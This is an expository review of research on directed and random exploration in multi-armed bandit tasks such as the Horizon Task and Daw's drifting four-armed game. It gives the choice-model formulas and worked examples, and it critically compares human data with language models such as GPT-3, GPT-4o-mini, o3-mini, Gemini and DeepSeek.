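Waltz and colleagues explain the two kinds of exploration with the example of a diner choosing between two dishes. The diner values the familiar pizza at 65 out of 100 and guesses 50 for an unknown special. Directed exploration adds a bonus to the special for what the diner would learn by trying it. A bonus of 20 points, for example, raises its value to 70. Random exploration then adds a chance amount to each dish's value. If it adds 1 to the pizza and 15 to the special, the diner chooses the special, 85 to 66. If it adds 10 to the pizza and takes 5 from the special, the diner chooses the pizza, 75 to 65.

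The choice model from 2014 does the same for the slot machines. For the first free choice,

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(D + b × I + s) / σ)).

D is the left machine's average payoff so far minus the right machine's. I is +1 if the left machine is less known, −1 if the right one is, and 0 in an equal game. The information bonus b is how many points the extra information is worth to a person, and s is a plain preference for the left side of the screen. The decision noise σ is 1 divided by the inverse temperature, so a higher σ means choices follow the payoffs less strictly.

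Made-up values illustrate how b and σ affect choices differently. In both example games the left machine trails by 8 points. With no bonus and σ = 5, the model gives a 17 percent chance of choosing it in either game. Doubling σ to 10 raises the chance to 31 percent in both. Adding an 8-point bonus while keeping σ at 10 raises it to 50 percent in the unequal game and leaves it at 31 percent in the equal one. A larger bonus would make the left machine the more likely choice in the unequal game, whereas noise alone cannot raise its chance above 50 percent.

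Wilson and colleagues fitted the model to each person's choices, separately for short and long games. The information bonus and decision noise both rose with the horizon, the bonus in 25 of 30 people and the noise in 28. In the long games, people chose the less-known machine half the time even when it trailed by 8 points, as it did in the unequal game described above.

That is more exploration than the situation warrants. Suppose the player has no prior expectations about the machines, tries the left one once, and then spends the last five choices on whichever has the better average. The second payoff lifts the left machine's average above 60 only about 8 percent of the time. This plan yields about 353 points on average, while staying with the right machine yields 360. Trying the left machine once under this plan is worthwhile only if it trails by less than about 4 points. Wilson and colleagues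 likewise found that people's information bonus exceeded the optimal one. The optimal policy also has no decision noise, so all random exploration counts as a loss by that standard, although noise is an easy way to explore for someone who cannot work out the right bonus.

The horizon's effect is easier to see in groups than in individuals. Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020) reported plain choice rates for 82 students in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*.

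| First free choice | One choice left | Six choices left | People whose rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less-known machine, unequal games | 51.5% | 54.9% | 47 of 82 |
| Lower-average machine, equal games | 28.8% | 35.5% | 57 of 82 |

The second increase is clear, but the first falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.084). By this measure, 35 of these 82 people did not explore in a directed way, which matters to anyone using directed exploration as a human baseline. Whether a person's score is stable from one session to the next is a separate question. The average effect is clear in much larger pooled data.

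There is also evidence that the two kinds of exploration are separate abilities. Waltz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which directed exploration grew during adolescence while random exploration stayed level. Inhibiting the frontal pole, the very front of the brain, reduced only directed exploration, and the drug atomoxetine changed only random exploration. In their own study, patients used less directed exploration than healthy volunteers but about as much random exploration.

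Sadeghiyeh and colleagues found a similar split. Students who strongly preferred money now to more money later showed less directed exploration but no difference in random exploration. Their directed exploration scores were lower because they were more inclined to choose the uncertain machine in the short games, which left less room for an increase in the long ones.

### Does the noise hide a pattern?

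"Decision noise" is a label for any variation in choices that the choice model doesn't predict. A player might follow a fixed rule, such as switching sides after two low payoffs or avoiding any machine that has just paid 13 because the number seems unlucky. A model that uses only the average payoffs would still count those choices as noise. If such rules explain the extra variability in long games, it is misleading to call that variability random exploration.

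In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) tested whether people's seemingly random choices depend on what is on the screen or on chance. They secretly showed people the same game twice, several minutes apart. Someone whose choices depend only on what is on the screen will choose the same machine both times. If someone instead picks the machine with the lower average purely by chance, with probability q each time, the two choices will differ with probability 2 × q × (1 − q), which is 37.5 percent when q is 0.25. The 65 students in the main analysis fell between these two predictions in both short and long games.

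Wang and Wilson then split the noise term into a part that stays the same when a game repeats and a part that is fresh each time. The repeating part accounted for about 14 percent of the variance, with a plausible range from 5 to 29 percent. This is a lower bound, because their method underestimated the size of the repeating noise by about a third in simulated data with known answers. Correcting for this would raise its share to roughly a quarter. The fresh part, up to 86 percent, need not be random either, since it includes everything that can differ between two showings of the same game, such as where the player was looking or what happened in the previous game.

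Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, looked for the missing rules with neural networks, which can pick up patterns that nobody has written into a formula. If the extra variability in long games followed such patterns, the networks should improve predictions more in long games than in short ones, narrowing the gap in predictability between them.

This study pooled earlier Horizon Task data from 1,392 people aged 10 to 74. More than half of the 1,270,695 trials are instructed pulls, and the main analyses predict one choice in each of 169,376 games. The logistic model reproduced the 2014 result, with a higher information bonus and more decision noise in the long games. Wilson is an author of this study and of the other human studies above, so they do not independently confirm one another.

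The team trained seven neural networks. One, a multilayer perceptron, received the whole game at once. Four were recurrent networks, which process the pulls one at a time, and one of these was deliberately limited to two hidden units. The other two used attention, a mechanism used in language models. The team trained each network on 80 percent of the games and tested it on a held-out 10 percent.

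Luo and colleagues measured fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that predicts no better than the overall frequency of left and right choices, and 1 for a model that gives every actual choice a probability of 100 percent. The logistic model scored 0.217 and the networks scored between 0.312 and 0.385. The typical probability given to the choice a person made was 58 percent for the logistic model and 62 to 65 percent for the networks, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

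So the old formula misses something, but the long games stayed harder to predict whatever information the networks had. The table gives the average share of first free choices that the networks predicted correctly.

| Model and information | Short games | Long games | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks, current game only | 81.1% | 73.1% | 8.0 |
| Networks, plus the player's identity | 81.9% | 75.9% | 6.0 |
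| Networks, each player's first game only | 82.8% | 75.3% | 7.5 |
| Recurrent networks, plus earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% | 5.4 |
| Logistic model, one fit for everybody | 80.7% | 73.2% | 7.5 |
| Logistic model, one fit per person | 79.9% | 73.7% | 6.1 |

The networks without player identity predicted choices no more accurately than the logistic model with a single fit for everybody. With identity added, the networks were about two points more accurate than the individually fitted logistic model in both short and long games, so the gap between short and long games was 6.0 points, almost unchanged from 6.1. Most of the networks' advantage in fit must come from assigning better probabilities to the choices, since they rarely differed from the logistic models on which machine the person would choose.

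Two rows deserve less weight than the others. The first-game test uses a tenth of 1,392 players, or only about 140 games, and the logistic model did better on it than the networks (88.1 percent in short games and 76.7 percent in long ones). The smallest gap, 5.4 points, comes from networks that got worse at the short games and no better at the long ones.

Luo and colleagues also followed each of the six free choices in the long games. Predictions improved towards the end, as they should if people vary their choices to learn and stop when learning is no longer useful. Some of this improvement would happen anyway, because most players have settled on a machine they like by the fifth or sixth choice.

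### What the remaining gap means

According to the abstract, random exploration "truly is substantially random". In the discussion, Luo and colleagues more cautiously acknowledge that the remaining difference does not by itself establish that the variability is irreducible. The cautious claim is the right one. The experiment rules out the explanation that the logistic formula is too crude to describe a pattern contained in the payoffs, the horizon and the player's identity, but it cannot rule out causes that nobody recorded. Luo and colleagues mention gaze, fidgeting, attention and boredom, and propose looking for them with cameras, eye tracking and measurements of pupil size and heart rate. Their check for the influence of earlier games was also limited, because the networks carried over only the instructed pulls from those games. They had no information about whether a free choice had gone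 badly, which is the event most likely to discourage a player from exploring next time.

Even if the variability is pure chance, people may not be adding it on purpose. Wang and Wilson found that the repeating and the fresh noise grew with the horizon in about the same proportion, as one would expect if people paid less attention to payoffs in long games while their noise stayed the same. The choice model can't distinguish this from an increase in noise. For example, halving the weight of an 8-point difference with a noise of 5 gives the same choice probabilities as keeping the full weight and doubling the noise to 10. Wang and Wilson propose using brain recordings to tell the two explanations apart.

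Chance in people's choices limits how accurately a model can predict them. Imagine a person who would choose the right-hand machine three times out of four if she could face the same game afresh each time. The best prediction is "right", which will be correct 75 percent of the time, and no model that uses only the information on the screen can do better. On first free choices in long games, the networks with player identity averaged about 76 percent, and quite different designs had similar scores. A model of people that reaches 75 percent on these choices may therefore be close to the maximum. Extra information, such as eye-tracking data, might raise the limit, but a model that scored 95 percent without it would give its makers reason to check whether it had seen the data during training.

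The limit also means that a program can predict people's choices accurately without playing like them. A perfect replica of this person, who chose right three times in four and left otherwise, would agree with her on only 62.5 percent of choices (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). A program that always answered "right" would agree with her on 75 percent but show no random exploration. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) therefore tests Centaur, a language model trained to imitate participants, on the Horizon Task both by having it predict recorded choices and by letting it play.

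### GPT-3 had lower regret and did not explore

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) reports the first well-known test of a language model on the task. Binz and Schulz turned each game into a short text about a casino with two slot machines, F and J, listed the four payoffs so far, and asked for the next choice. They compared the largest GPT-3 model's answers with human data from another Horizon Task study.

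In short games, GPT-3's regret was indistinguishable from people's. In long games, GPT-3 started with lower regret than people, hardly higher than its regret in short games. People then improved more from choice to choice, and by the last choice their regret was slightly lower than GPT-3's, though the difference could be due to chance. Over the whole experiment, GPT-3 averaged 2.72 points of regret per choice, compared with 3.24 for people.

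The way regret changed during the games suggests the reason. People gave up points early in the long games and got some of them back later, while GPT-3 gave up no extra points at the start. Binz and Schulz checked this by fitting regressions to the first free choices. GPT-3's choices followed the difference in payoffs. The horizon had no detectable effect on how closely they followed it in equal games or on how often the model took the less-known machine in unequal games, though it affects both in people.

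GPT-3 even showed the opposite preference in unequal games, strongly favouring the machine it had already seen three times, with no reason to do so. Binz and Schulz suspect this comes from its training, because a program trained to predict the next word learns that a recently seen phrase is likely to come up again. They compare it to perseveration in people, which other influences seem to outweigh in this task.

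Binz and Schulz also read GPT-3's sensitivity to payoffs as a sign of rudimentary random exploration. This reading is generous, because a player who always takes the machine with the higher average is also sensitive to payoffs. They had also set the model to give its most probable answer every time, so the same text produced the same choice. In Wang and Wilson's repeated games, such a player would make the same choice whenever a game was repeated. Fitting the logistic model to its choices could still produce a decision-noise value similar to a human's, but all of that noise would be the repeating kind, which makes up only a small part of the estimate for people.

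GPT-3 could do well without exploring because the task has only six choices and hardly rewards exploration. By the same rough calculation as before, when the two machines have the same average, trying the less-known one once is worth about 11 points more over the rest of the game than staying put. When its average is 4 points lower, the benefit is gone. Random exploration loses points in nearly every game. A player who ignores the horizon and always takes the better average will usually beat people, who give up points for information they have too few chances to use. So a player can have low regret in this task without exploring at all, and regret below the human level is some reason to suspect that the player isn't exploring.

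### CogBench and its human scale

Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) included the Horizon Task among the seven experiments in *CogBench*, a test suite they ran on 35 language models, again with settings that made the answers repeatable. In one example game, machine F has paid 37 and 28 dollars, machine J has paid 15 and 11 dollars, and the model must choose between them with one round left.

Their scores put a player who chooses at random at 0 and the average person at 1. The formula is

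score = (model − random player) / (average person − random player).

Coda-Forno and colleagues report one score for earnings and two for exploration. The earnings score is scaled so that random play scores 0 and people score 1. If random play earned 50 dollars, people earned 55 and a model earned 56, the model would score 1.2. The directed exploration score measures how much more often the less-known machine is chosen when the horizon is longer. The random exploration score measures how much less the payoffs influence choices at the longer horizon, in games where both machines have been sampled equally often.

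Of the seven well-known models that Coda-Forno and colleagues discuss in detail, including GPT-4, Claude-1 and Claude-2, all but Google's text-bison earned more than people. Yet nearly all of them lacked human-like exploration, and the researchers conclude that the high earnings came mainly from exploitation. LLaMA-2-70-chat was different, with more random exploration than people. It is a version of LLaMA-2-70 with further training on conversation and human feedback. The extra training changed how the model explored, but the two versions performed about equally well across the test suite, so earnings alone would not have revealed the change.

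The 0-to-1 scale works better for earnings than for exploration. A player who chooses at random and a player who always picks the option with the higher observed average each score 0 on both exploration measures, because the horizon does not affect their choices. Only earnings distinguish them, since the second player earns more than most people. A higher exploration score is not better, because people already value information more than is optimal in this task. A model with a directed exploration score of 2 would be further from human behavior than one with a score of 1, and probably further from optimal play too.

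All the models in these two studies date from 2023 or earlier, and none had a thinking mode. In *NeuReasoner*, Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026) ran the CogBench experiments on three sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose thinking mode can be switched on and off. They also tried to get the benefits of thinking with the mode off, by having the model call itself repeatedly with different reasoning instructions. With a large enough model, this matched thinking mode on several kinds of problem, including learning from rewards, but not on decisions under uncertainty. It consistently fell short on a bandit whose better arm changes from time to time and on a game of inflating a balloon without bursting it.

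Their Horizon Task run was a single session of about 100 trials, while people in the studies by Waltz and by Wilson played 120 and 320 games. Only the first free choice of each game counts towards the exploration measures, so such a short session provides little data for estimating them. It might be enough to rank models by earnings, but an information bonus is a small shift in a noisy choice. Even with 82 people playing, Sadeghiyeh and colleagues could not reliably measure its rise with the horizon.

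## Choice models fitted to people and language models

The Horizon Task separates directed from random exploration by dictating a player's first pulls. Researchers can also let people choose freely throughout and use a choice model to separate the two. After every payoff, the model estimates how good each arm should seem to the player and how uncertain the player should be about it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, since published in the *INFORMS Journal on Data Science*. They gave two games that people had already played to language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and fitted the same formulas to every player, human or machine.

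The shorter game has two arms with fixed average payoffs and lasts ten rounds. The longer one has four arms whose payoffs drift over 300 rounds. Psychologists have argued for years about whether people playing the longer game seek out the arms they know least about.

### A game in which information goes stale

Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006), in *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, designed the drifting game so that players could never finish learning. Four slot machines each pay between 1 and 100 points, and each machine's average moves a little on every trial, whether or not anybody plays it. The article's *Supplementary Methods* (2006) give the rule:

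next average = 0.9836 × current average + 0.0164 × 50 + random step

The random step has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and payoffs vary around the current average with a standard deviation of 4. The rule also pulls every average towards 50, halving its distance from 50 in about 42 trials. A player who keeps choosing a machine that pays 70 cannot know that another has risen to 85.

To estimate what players believe, Daw and colleagues used a Kalman filter. The filter holds an estimate of each machine's average and a standard deviation for that estimate, which is the player's uncertainty. After a payoff, it updates the chosen machine:

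- learning rate = uncertainty² / (uncertainty² + 4²)
- new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × prediction error
- new uncertainty² = (1 − learning rate) × old uncertainty²

Before the next trial, every estimate moves towards 50 according to the drift rule, and every squared uncertainty becomes 0.9836² × its old value + 2.8².

Suppose a player expects 60 points from a machine, with an uncertainty of 4, and receives 70. The learning rate is 16 / (16 + 16) = 0.5, so the estimate rises to 65 and the uncertainty falls to 2.8. The drift step then moves the estimate to 64.75 and raises the uncertainty to 3.9. With an initial uncertainty of 12, the learning rate would have been 144 / 160 = 0.9, and the estimate would have risen to 69. If nobody plays a machine, the uncertainty about it grows until it levels off at about 15.5 points.

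### Do people seek uncertainty when payoffs drift?

Daw and colleagues put 14 people in a brain scanner for 300 trials each. Afterwards, 11 of the 14 said that they had occasionally tried the different machines to find out which was paying best. The researchers then compared three choice rules: epsilon-greedy, softmax, and softmax with an uncertainty bonus. The third rule replaces each machine's estimate with

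estimate + φ × uncertainty,

where φ is the number of points a player would give up for each point of uncertainty. A positive φ indicates directed exploration.

Softmax fitted better than epsilon-greedy. Adding the uncertainty bonus did not improve the fit, because the best-fitting value of φ was practically zero. In separate fits for each person, φ was negative for 8 of the 14. Even with the bonus included, about 90 percent of exploratory choices went to a machine whose estimate plus bonus was lower than another machine's. Daw and colleagues concluded that people explored by softmax, and they found no sign that uncertainty guided exploration.

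One reason for doubt is that the fit implied people believed the averages jumped by about 51 points per trial, when the true figure was 2.8. A Kalman filter with that setting has a learning rate of about 0.99, so its estimate for a machine depends almost entirely on the machine's last payoff. Its uncertainties may bear little relation to those of a person who remembers earlier payoffs.

The other reason is perseveration, the tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of its payoff. In a drifting game, the machine chosen last is usually also the one the player knows best, so a player who values information but tends to repeat choices is drawn both toward uncertain machines and away from them. If a model uses a single term for both tendencies, the estimate of that term can come out near zero. The *Supplementary Methods* similarly suggest that the bonus reflected runs of repeated choices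 rather than a taste for exploring.

Chakroun, Mathar and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, gave perseveration its own term. Thirty-one men played the game three times, a week apart, once on a placebo and once on each of two drugs that act on dopamine. The team compared eight choice models, and the best in every session combined the Kalman filter with this choice rule:

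P(a) is proportional to exp(β × [estimate(a) + φ × uncertainty(a) + ρ × repeat(a)])

Here repeat(a) is 1 for the machine chosen last and 0 for the others, so ρ is how many points repeating a choice is worth to the player. The same kind of model also fitted Daw's original data best.

Zhang and colleagues refitted the placebo data. Without the extra term, the average φ was 0.16, indistinguishable from zero. With it, φ was 0.88 and ρ was 5.45. For example, a player might have just played machine A, with an estimate of 65 and an uncertainty of 4, and be choosing between it and machine B, with an estimate of 60 and an uncertainty of 12. At the fitted β of 0.168, the estimates alone give A a 70 percent chance of being chosen. The uncertainty bonus lowers this to 42 percent, and the 5.45 points for repeating A raise it to 64 percent, offsetting most of the uncertainty bonus's effect.

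There is some evidence that φ, the parameter for directed exploration, measures something real. L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, reduced directed exploration but left random exploration and perseveration unchanged. An artifact of the formula would be less likely to change on its own in this way. *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration* reports the opposite change in directed exploration in a disease that destroys dopamine cells.

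People still differ widely in how they respond to uncertainty. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012), in *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, argue that the motive to learn about the unknown competes with the motive to avoid it as potentially dangerous. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* also starts from evidence for both tendencies. In the refitted placebo data, φ has a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.85 across people. If the values follow a bell curve, about 15 percent of people have a negative φ. The extra terms also improve prediction only slightly. The typical probability that the formula gave to a person's actual choice was 52 percent for softmax alone and 54 percent with both extra terms. The average person in this game seems to explore in a directed way, but the effect is modest and detecting it depends on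 separating it from habit.

### Two effects of uncertainty in a ten-round game

Samuel Gershman's 2018 article *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration* examines whether uncertainty affects choices in more than one way. In the data that Zhang and colleagues used, 45 people recruited online each played 20 games of ten rounds, with two new machines in every game. Each machine's average was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, so many machines lost points on average. Each machine's payoffs varied around its average with a standard deviation of about 3.2. The averages stayed fixed during a game, so the Kalman filter here runs without its drift step.

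Gershman's probit model gives the probability of choosing machine 1 as

P(1) = N(w₁ × V + w₂ × RU + w₃ × V / TU).

N(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so N(0) is 50 percent and N(1) is 84 percent. V is the difference between the two estimates. RU, the relative uncertainty, is the uncertainty about machine 1 minus that about machine 2. TU, the total uncertainty, is the square root of the sum of the two squared uncertainties.

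A positive w₂ indicates directed exploration. The third term reduces the effect of a difference in estimated value when the player is unsure about both machines, so choices become more random. With w₃ = 1 and the other two weights at zero, the formula is equivalent to Thompson sampling. The difference between a Thompson player's two draws has a mean of V and a standard deviation of TU, so the player chooses machine 1 with probability N(V / TU).

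Zhang and colleagues refitted Gershman's data and got average weights of 0.025, 0.140 and 0.877. With these values, a 4-point lead for machine 1 has quite different effects depending on the uncertainties:

| Uncertainty about machine 1 | Uncertainty about machine 2 | Chance of choosing machine 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 82% |
| 9 | 9 | 65% |
| 3 | 9 | 36% |

People in this game thus combine something close to Thompson sampling with a bonus for the less-known arm. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* tested the two effects with 31 people and machines labelled "safe" (always the same payoff) or "risky". Swapping which machine is risky reverses the relative uncertainty without changing the total. Making both machines risky instead of safe raises the total while the relative uncertainty stays at zero. Both relative and total uncertainty guided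 choices. The effect of total uncertainty may not extend to drifting payoffs, because Chakroun and colleagues found that including a term for it made predictions slightly worse.

### Language models in the ten-round game

Zhang and colleagues tested six language models, all now well behind those of late 2026. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 have no thinking mode, so they were asked either for a bare number or to "think out loud" first. For o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers varied the level of built-in thinking. DeepSeek-R1 always reasons before it answers. Each set-up played 300 games, the same total as 15 of Gershman's participants, and received a list of its earlier choices and payoffs before every round.

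Reasoning sometimes led to explicit directed exploration. In one sample answer, Gemini had averaged −7 over two pulls of machine 1 and −5.67 over three pulls of machine 2. It chose machine 1 and explained that it had played that machine less.

The table gives the average parameters of the softmax model with both extra terms, and the regret per game.

| Player | β | φ (uncertainty) | ρ (repeating) | Regret |
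|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | −0.26 | 0.59 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, thinking aloud | 0.29 | 0.11 | −0.10 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.26 | −0.11 | 1.10 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking aloud | 0.30 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 | −0.22 | 0.52 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking aloud | 0.32 | 2.55 | 2.02 | 16.6 |
| o3-mini, low thinking | 0.38 | 1.20 | 3.91 | 11.9 |
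| o3-mini, high thinking | 0.42 | 2.56 | 4.64 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 0.15 | 0.36 | 2.41 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high thinking | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.24 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.59 | 3.61 | 4.72 | 14.0 |
| UCB | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 14.7 |

More reasoning raised both β and φ in all five comparisons, so choices followed the estimates more strictly and favoured uncertain arms more. Gemini 2.5 Flash with high thinking came closest to people, with nearly identical β and φ. But reasoning didn't always bring models closer to people. DeepSeek-R1 had more than three times the human uncertainty bonus (φ), and o3-mini went from near the human value at low thinking to more than twice it at high thinking.

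Gemini 2.5 Flash resembles people less closely than the near-match suggests. Its regret was 40 percent higher than theirs. The two machines' averages differ by 11.3 points on average, so people's regret per game was about the loss from one pull of the worse machine, and Gemini's was about the loss from 1.4 pulls. The near-match also depends on using softmax. Gershman's probit model predicted both people and Gemini better, and under it Gemini's third weight was 2.11, against 0.88 for people. By that measure, Gemini's choices followed the uncertainty-adjusted lead more than twice as strictly.

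Directed exploration also did not reliably lower regret over ten rounds. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash without reasoning had the lowest regrets in the table, and both slightly avoided uncertain arms. Reasoning increased regret in three of the five comparisons.

No single model reproduces the variation in φ among people, even when its average is close to theirs. The standard deviation of φ is 0.85 across Gershman's participants, while repeated runs of a single model typically differ by 0.05 to 0.5. Every set-up in the table except DeepSeek-R1 has a φ within two standard deviations of the human mean, so a person could plausibly have any of those values. More runs would measure each model's average more precisely but would not make its runs vary as much as people do.

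### Three hundred rounds with fixed payoffs

Zhang and colleagues also extended the two-armed game to 300 rounds, still with fixed averages, but only the models played this version. The models with the most reasoning had about the same regret as UCB, so the length of the game alone did not hurt their performance. In a separate test of the three models without a thinking mode, changing how randomly they picked words made no systematic difference to their exploration.

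The researchers then estimated α, the rate at which exploration shrinks in the model by Ding and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had values near 0, meaning that their noise hardly declined. Turning on thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.288 to 0.391, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the closest to the optimum of 0.5. They say that o3-mini, whose α was above 0.5, explores too little and settles on early leaders too soon.

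An α of 0.5 is best only for endless games, and the best value for shorter games is generally higher. An α of 0.391 is therefore further from the best value for 300 rounds than from 0.5, and o3-mini may have been closer to the best value than Zhang's label suggests.

The scale of the payoffs is a bigger problem. Ding's formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to payoffs of 0 or 1. That noise is large for those payoffs but small in this game, where the averages typically differ by 11 points. Even at α = 0, it would make a player choose an arm that trails by 5 points only about once in 5,000 choices. The formula as printed in Zhang's article doesn't rescale the payoffs. Without rescaling, an α near 0 would describe an almost greedy player, not an extreme over-explorer.

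These runs also used newer versions of some models than the main experiment did. The *Online Appendix for "Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans"* warns against attributing differences between the two sets of results to game length alone.

### People and models in the drifting game

Each set-up played the four-armed game 15 times, for 300 rounds each time, while each of Chakroun's 31 men played it once. The last column gives the typical probability that the fitted formula assigned to a player's actual choice when that player was left out of the fitting.

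| Player | β | φ | ρ | Regret | Probability of actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.168 | 0.88 | 5.45 | 1,509 | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.094 | −7.98 | 6.56 | 3,599 | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini, thinking aloud | 0.044 | −10.46 | 2.40 | 2,473 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.082 | −6.06 | 10.93 | 3,686 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking aloud | 0.096 | −2.76 | 0.73 | 1,504 | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.137 | −4.42 | −0.53 | 3,089 | 90% |
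| DeepSeek-V3, thinking aloud | 0.092 | −3.46 | 0.82 | 1,678 | 68% |
| o3-mini, low thinking | 0.073 | −6.56 | 12.08 | 3,064 | 84% |
| o3-mini, high thinking | 0.103 | −4.19 | −3.69 | 1,804 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 0.100 | −4.19 | 4.64 | 2,551 | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high thinking | 0.109 | −2.93 | −2.06 | 1,551 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.135 | −2.46 | −2.01 | 1,532 | 73% |
| UCB | 0.057 | −9.98 | −2.49 | 2,308 | 83% |

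Every language model has a negative φ, whatever its thinking setting. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models failed to use uncertainty effectively to guide their exploration here. People chose the machine with the best average so far at a fairly steady rate, while the models' rates fluctuated widely and typically peaked around round 50. UCB had a similar early peak. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models and UCB committed to a machine as if payoffs were fixed, and adjusted only after evidence against it had built up.

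Reasoning reduced regret by 31 to 59 percent in all five comparisons. Gemini 2.0 Flash thinking aloud, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with high thinking all came within 45 points of people's regret. The standard errors are 125 points for people and about 170 to 250 for these models, so the four are effectively tied, although the article says people had the lowest regret of all. People did clearly better than every model that answered without reasoning.

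Regret has a slightly different meaning here. On each round, it is the highest payoff that any machine would have given, luck included, minus the payoff received. Even a player who always chose the machine with the highest average would therefore have some regret.

The human advantage over the standard algorithms is weak evidence of human skill, because all three algorithms assumed fixed payoffs and averaged all of a machine's past payoffs. Suppose a machine averages 70 over 100 pulls and then drops to 40. After 20 more pulls, the all-time average is still 65. A learner with a constant learning rate of 0.49, about what the Kalman filter settles on for a machine played every round, lowers its estimate to 48 after two pulls.

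UCB was also handicapped by its exploration bonus, which depended on the spread of a machine's observed payoffs. The researchers set that spread to 2 for a machine with a single pull, so its bonus is only 8.6 points by round 300. One machine in this game starts with an average of 20. If its first pull yields 20, UCB will not return to it while any other machine scores above about 29, even though its average drifts towards 50 and is expected to reach about 44 by round 100. An algorithm that discounted old payoffs would have been a fairer comparison, but Zhang and colleagues did not run one.

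The human data come from the placebo session, which is the right choice because L-dopa reduces directed exploration. But each man played the game in three sessions, and Chakroun and colleagues balanced the order of the drugs, so about two-thirds of the men must have played one or two full games before their placebo session. All of them had also practised outside the scanner. The models started without any experience and were told only that the machines "provide uncertain rewards over time", not that the average payoffs drift. People may therefore have adapted better to drift partly because they had more experience. Their task was harder in other respects, because they had 1.5 seconds for each choice and had to remember past payoffs, while the models received a complete list.

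### What a negative uncertainty bonus measures

UCB adds an uncertainty bonus on every round, yet its fitted φ in the drifting game is −9.98. So a negative φ does not prove that a player has no rule for seeking uncertain arms.

This happens because the formula uses the Kalman filter's uncertainty rather than UCB's. The filter models a player who knows that the payoffs drift and how fast, so its uncertainty about a neglected machine grows every round. UCB as run does not account for drift, so its bonus for that machine hardly grows. When UCB keeps choosing the same machine, it is choosing the one with the least uncertainty under the filter, and a long run of such choices makes the fit show an aversion to uncertainty. The same could happen with a language model that nobody has told about the drift.

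GPT-4o-mini's results fit this explanation. A softmax based only on the estimates gave its actual choices a typical probability of 36 percent. Adding φ raised that to 94 percent, and adding ρ barely changed it. Because its choices are so predictable and its regret is more than twice the human figure, GPT-4o-mini is probably staying with one machine for long stretches. The perseveration term depends only on the last choice, so it cannot represent a preference that grows with every repetition. The uncertainty term can, because the gap in uncertainty between the played machine and the neglected ones keeps widening. The same problem arose in Daw's 2006 experiment, in a less extreme form.

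The low values of β are also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues took them as evidence of more random exploration than in people, but the formula predicted every language model's choices better than it predicted people's. β multiplies the whole bracket, so a player with a small β and a large φ can still choose very consistently. Under the simplest softmax, which omits the two extra terms, o3-mini with high thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash with high thinking and DeepSeek-R1 explored less randomly than people, with β values of 0.22 to 0.26 against 0.16.

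The product of β and φ is a better measure of how strongly uncertainty affects a choice than φ alone. It is about +0.15 per point of uncertainty for people and ranges from about −0.26 to −0.75 for the language models. When GPT-4o-mini thought aloud, the product went from −0.75 to −0.46, so the model avoided uncertain machines less strongly, even though its φ went from −7.98 to −10.46.

Fits to simulated players with known rules can also mislead. In the fixed game of 300 rounds, Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula to epsilon-greedy players, which ignore uncertainty. The fitted φ was −4.5 for players that explored on 10 percent of rounds and +27 for those that explored on 90 percent. No version of UCB in the same test had a φ above 1.8. In the ten-round game, Gershman's probit formula contains Thompson sampling exactly, with w₃ = 1, but the researchers' Thompson player had a fitted w₃ of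 only 0.18. It started with different beliefs about the machines than the filter assumed.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that for algorithms and language models the parameters are a projection of behaviour onto a human-derived formula, and do not imply that the underlying process is the same. They also simulated 100 players who followed the softmax formula and recovered the true parameters closely, with a φ of 0.87 where the true value was 0.88. This shows that the fitting procedure works when the formula is right, but it does not show that φ measures directed exploration in players that follow some other rule.

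The filter's settings may also contain an error. Zhang and colleagues give 4 and 2.8 as the variances of the payoffs and the drift, whereas Daw's and Chakroun's teams give them as standard deviations. If the fits treated them as variances, the filter's uncertainty about a machine left unchosen for a long time would level off at 9.3 points instead of 15.5, and the fitted φ would be too large by a factor of up to about 1.7. This would inflate the bonuses of both people and models but probably wouldn't change their signs.

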